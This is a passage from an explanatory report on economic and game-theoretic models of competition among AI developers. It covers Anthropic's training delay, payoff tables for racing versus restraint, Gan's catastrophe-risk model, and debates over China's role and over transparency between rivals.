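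Anthropic's delay is longer and has a different cause. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and it wants other companies to do the same, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

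Anthropic announced the delay eight days after OpenAI's loss figures came out, but the figures are unlikely to have caused it, because Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September. At the rate Epoch AI's index rose in 2025, six weeks of progress is about 1.7 points, less than Gemini 3 Pro's margin when it took the lead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) also points out that the delay covers only pretraining and leaves the company's other research running. Anthropic was slightly ahead on several tests and had just raised a lot of money, so it could wait. In many of the models, a leader behaves this way, although a sincere change of mind would look the same from outside.

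In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to make pacing possible, according to IFP. After Amodei called for restraint in a September essay, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced their support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies.

No single finding prompted these calls. IFP notes that Anthropic's own tests showed AI improving faster than before, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. The leaders seem to have acted because they expected AI to take over AI research soon and because of incidents like the one in July. A company also gives up little by saying it would slow down if others did. Such statements fit Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of danger, in which firms will pace together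 but race if they expect a rival to race. They fit equally well with companies wanting credit for caution while not expecting others to agree to slow down.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and doesn't address how fast companies develop AI. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from speeding up as it did before, though the audits could make their work safer. Anthropic put off its training run two months later, although the accord didn't require any company to do so.

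## Where the models mislead, and how to tell

The record of AI developers since 2020 is too short to show which model of a research race fits them. But a company's sales, accidents and chip purchases can show that one of a model's assumptions is wrong, even when its prediction can't be tested.

### Payoffs that nobody has measured

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or speed up by doing less to reduce risk. The country that finishes first receives $A$ and the other receives $B$. If only one speeds up, the slower one has a chance $x$, below one half, of finishing first. If either speeds up, both suffer a harm $c$ when AGI arrives.

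When its rival keeps to the normal pace, a country that speeds up gains $(0.5-x)(A-B)$ and loses $c$. If $A$ is 100, $B$ is 40 and $x$ is 0.3, the gain is 12. The table shows what a country expects to get.

| Harm | Neither speeds up | It speeds up alone | Only its rival speeds up | Both speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 | 77 | 53 | 65 |
| 20 | 70 | 62 | 38 | 50 |

When the harm is 5, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by speeding up no matter what the other does, but when both speed up, each gets 65 instead of 70. When the harm is 20, neither gains by speeding up alone, so restraint can last if each expects it of the other. The value of second place, $B$, matters just as much. If it were 80 instead of 40, speeding up would gain a country only 4, and even a harm of 5 would end the dilemma.

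Nobody has measured any of these numbers. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives readers sliders for entering their own estimates.

With any of these numbers, a country in the model that expects its rival to speed up will speed up too. But this depends on assuming that a second reckless country adds no further harm. If it added 15 to a harm of 20, a country with a reckless rival would get 35 by speeding up too and 38 by holding back, so it would do better to hold back. Abraham and colleagues list this among the changes that could alter their results. Accident records would give some evidence about the assumption. A second racer adds danger of its own if serious accidents come from many developers' systems rather than only the most advanced one.

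### Revenue along the way

In Loury's race, a developer earns nothing until it wins, whereas AI developers earn money from each model they release. Whether this revenue makes them race less hard depends on what customers pay for.

In a longer version of their model, Abraham and colleagues have AGI arrive at random, with both countries earning revenue in each round until it does. In the case with a harm of 5 and a 10 per cent chance of AGI arriving in each round, restraint becomes stable once the normal pace earns about 0.8 more per round than speeding up alone. This assumes that each country picks one pace and keeps it. If speeding up earns more, revenue makes the race harder to stop.

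A company's sales after a rival overtakes it would show which case applies. If customers leave within weeks, faster developers earn more, but if most stay, a company with a good product can wait without losing much revenue.

In the longer version, news that AGI is near could also end restraint between countries that had kept to it for years. Suppose a country earns the same each round at either pace, and each would respond to a rival's acceleration by speeding up for good. With a harm of 5, the equations imply that restraint lasts only while AGI has less than about a 42 per cent chance of arriving in each round. Above that, a country that speeds up is too likely to win before its rival can respond. A round is the time a country needs to notice and react, so quicker detection would help by lowering the chance that AGI arrives within a round.

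### When there is no finish line

A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that AI has no "clear end point", and that Chinese laboratories could follow closely if American ones built superintelligence. If so, a developer that falls behind has less reason to give up, because it could still be ahead in five years. News of a wide gap then loses much of its calming effect, as it did in the missile race of the 1960s.

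Even a developer that reaches AGI first may not win much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suggest in *Against racing to AGI* that dominating a rival may take a very large lead. If AI systems had numbered levels of capability, a level 30 system might decisively beat a level 15 system but not a level 29 one. Rivals might also catch up by stealing the leader's model.

The time rivals take to match a new ability is the best sign of whether the race has a finish line, a point after which the leader can't be caught. Rivals previewed their own reasoning models within about three months of OpenAI's. If such delays grew longer as AI systems took over more of the research, one developer might be gaining a permanent lead.

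### Experience, and rivals that differ

If experience raises a developer's discovery rate, as in Doraszelski's model, fruitless years needn't discourage it. Suppose a developer gives its approach a 40 per cent chance of working, and that if the approach works, the discovery rate is 0.05 in the first year and doubles every year. After three years without success, the developer gives the approach only a 32 per cent chance, but the discovery rate if it works has risen to 0.4. The expected discovery rate, which is the chance multiplied by the rate, has risen from 0.02 to 0.13, so the developer has much more reason to continue than when it began. Models with a constant rate would predict that it loses interest.

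Experience seems to help AI developers, though not reliably. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Some companies consistently got higher scores from the same computing power, but two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in how efficiently they used computing power. If newcomers with enough chips regularly matched established developers within a year, the assumption of a constant rate would be fairly safe.

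Most of the models also assume that rivals are identical and so respond to news in the same way. Abraham and colleagues note that one country might gain more from coming first, or be better able to push the risks onto others. News of danger could then slow one developer and leave the other racing. Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run is a small test of how alike the developers are. If one rival slows down in the coming months and another doesn't, models with identical firms will have left out an important difference between developers.

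### When effort can't rise

Good news can't raise total effort if developers already use every chip, power connection and expert they can get. It raises prices instead, and developers can go faster only by moving resources from something else. If those resources come from safety work, good news could do more harm than it would in a race where total effort can grow.

In the data that Mertens and colleagues collected, the best model at the end of the period was trained with nearly 5,000 times as much computation as the best one at the start. They doubt that such growth can continue, and expect progress at the frontier to slow considerably if it doesn't. Gan takes the growth of computing power as given, so the laboratories in Gan's model can only divide it differently.

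Chip markets would show whether chip supply is limiting developers. If rental prices and waiting times jump after good news while the amount of working hardware grows no faster than planned, developers are bidding against each other for the same chips.

### Safety that customers pay for

In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, unsafe development earned a player 1.4 more per round than safe development, whatever the rival did, so the only reward for developing safely was avoiding a setback. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reproduces the game, gives the payoffs.

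Some safety work makes a product easier to sell. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency pays for the mistake, so both the agency and its supplier may invest in preventing such errors.

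Suppose two businesses sell products whose similarity is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each has costs of 30 per unit, including the cost of its chatbot's errors, and no customer would pay more than 100. If one business cuts its costs to 25 by making its chatbot safer, Tsoy's equations imply that, before the cost of the improvement, its profit rises by 25 per cent and its rival's falls by 9 per cent. Part of the gain comes from the rival's customers, so Tsoy finds that competing businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. The chatbot's supplier may invest too little, because it can't charge for all the benefit it creates.

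Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and excludes catastrophes. Customers will pay for a chatbot that gives correct advice, but they have little reason to pay extra for a lower chance of a disaster that would hurt everybody. Competition could therefore raise spending on preventing everyday errors and lower spending on preventing catastrophes, and you couldn't see this from a company's total safety spending. If companies delay releases to fix faults that customers complain about, but not to finish tests that customers never see, the usual assumption still holds for the safety work that matters most.

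### Who suffers from a disaster

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can rely on the other's wish to survive because a disaster would ruin both. If an accident ruined only the firm that caused it, a rival might gain customers and would have less reason to slow down after learning that the technology was dangerous. If the victims were mostly outsiders and the firms faced no liability, news of danger might not slow any of them.

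Now that Anthropic's shares trade on the stock market, an accident at another company would give some evidence about whether accidents hurt the whole industry or only the company responsible. If Anthropic's share price fell too, investors would probably be expecting regulation or public anger to hurt the whole industry. If it rose, they would probably be expecting customers to switch to Anthropic. Either result might hold only for accidents of a similar size, since a small accident could hurt one company while a large one hurt them all.

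### Decisiveness

The predictions about safety depend more on decisiveness than on anything else, but nobody has measured it for AI. The nearest substitute is work by Mertens and colleagues, who measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. They found that computing power explained 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance among frontier models. Across all 809 models, ten times the computing power multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2.

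The race is less decisive than that suggests, because individual models vary widely around the trend. Even after allowing for company and release date, models at the 90th percentile used computing power 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If this variation follows a bell curve, a model with twice the computing power of a comparable rival would outscore it about 63 per cent of the time, and a model with ten times as much would do so about 87 per cent of the time.

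These percentages are a rough guide at best. The data end in March 2025, before most reasoning models came out, and a developer can train several models and release the best. The percentages also concern computing power, whereas the models of safety depend on how much a company gains by skipping a month of tests. Release dates and market shares could show that. Small leads matter a great deal if companies that release an ability a month before their rivals still have more customers a year later, but companies gain very little by cutting tests if the advantage disappears when the next model comes out.

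### What happens when Gan changes the inputs

The 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and the 18 months of racing in Gan's scenario are both inputs. Gan took the 75 per cent figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also tuned the strength of the contest so that laboratories would put half their computing power into capability research.

Tuning the strength of the contest can't make the laboratories choose 50 per cent if racing at full speed takes less than about 13 months. A shorter race concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so a laboratory reduces its exposure by getting through those months quickly. In a nine-month race, a laboratory whose rivals chose 50 per cent would do better to almost stop or to go as fast as possible than to match them.

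Despite that failure, a short race could still be intense. When Gan keeps the contest at its original strength, laboratories in a nine-month race put 95 per cent of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows.

The tuning also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, because the laboratories would then go beyond 50 per cent even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Those surveys don't assume a rapid takeoff, so their figures should be lower than the model's. But someone who thinks the danger is that low can't use Gan's figures for how much of the risk comes from the contest.

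The table shows how far the results move when Gan keeps the strength of the contest fixed and changes something else.

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 50% | 75% |
| Winner's prize is a quarter of the industry's final value, not half | 8% | 49% |
| Two laboratories | 11% | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories | 95% | 81% |
| Full-speed race takes 9 months | 95% | 77% |
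| Full-speed race takes 36 months | 33% | 66% |

The size of the prize matters so much because the assumed speed determines only the product of the prize's share and the strength of the contest. A large prize that depends weakly on speed is therefore as consistent with the assumed speed as a small prize that depends on it strongly.

The rows for different numbers of laboratories assume that adding a laboratory doesn't by itself make the industry more dangerous. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, research shares can fall as laboratories join, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

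The size of the prize also determines how rivals would react if one laboratory slowed down slightly. With three laboratories, rivals slow down too if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main case, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount, so rivals would not react to a slight slowdown.

The benefit of coordination is more robust to these changes than the speed of the race is. In the cases Gan reports, a common rule with no deadline lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 4 to 10 per cent. This result still depends on the model's assumption that safety knowledge keeps building up during a delay and makes every later system less dangerous.

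### Whether racing makes sense

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is in no country's interest, not even the likely winner's. They start from the payoffs that supporters of racing assume, where only the ranking matters, and lower two of them. They lower the payoff when both sides race because haste raises several catastrophic risks, including nuclear war, and the payoff from racing alone because coming first may not bring lasting domination.

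| | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true of strict dominance, but in the last row the payoff from racing is still never lower than the payoff from holding back, and it is higher if the rival races. Their case therefore relies heavily on the further claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. They add that deterrence and enforceable agreements could help, and take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

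The best reply is that competitors may race even when racing is bad for them, as firms in a crowded market do in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. The race models may therefore be right about what developers will do even if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right about what countries should do.

### Whether anyone is racing

Much of the American argument for speed rests on the belief that China is racing too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke dispute that belief in The Wire China. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is near and regard the current approach as promising but probably inadequate. The government's priority is to spread AI through the economy.

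Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based partly on work with Ó hÉigeartaigh, adds that China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI and that the government has made no concerted effort to pool computing power. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about \$2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested \$13 billion in OpenAI. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race if that idea becomes widely accepted.

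The best reply to the objection comes from Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves, who say the race to AGI is real but is between American companies. Most of the models describe companies, so they can apply without a Chinese rival. The objection mainly weakens models of a race between two states, such as the one by Abraham and colleagues. A Chinese project that pooled chips from several companies to build AGI would be strong evidence that the objection no longer held.

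If they are right about China, evidence that the current approach can reach AGI becomes more sensitive. In Hussain's model of the race, such evidence raises spending most among competitors who doubted the approach. A government that thinks language models are inadequate would therefore react more strongly than OpenAI and Google, which are already convinced. China's limited supply of advanced chips would restrain its response for a while.

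### Whether clarity would calm rivals

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about whether moving faster would make the world safer. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI, when governments can't tell how capable their rivals are and assume the worst. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises. In her view, faster development would shorten the period before AGI, if governments could follow one another's progress. She adds that AGI could help leaders foresee how a rival would react to their decisions.

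Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, in effect replies that speed is the danger, because competitors cut corners. One of his examples is that outside testers get less and less time with new models. Kreps's argument also depends on the openness of companies and governments, and the volume's editors suggest that competitive pressure may make them less willing to be open.

Kreps's case for openness is stronger than her case for speed. Governments could publish test results and computing totals, two of the signals she has in mind, without developing AI any faster. Even then, the models of capability predict that clarity would calm rivals whose capabilities are far apart but could make closely matched rivals more reckless. Kreps is also mainly concerned with war between states, and a policy that made war less likely could still make an accident more likely.

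The two also disagree about how long the ambiguous period will last. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage's forecast is closer to the truth, the ambiguous period will be short anyway, and hurrying would gain little.
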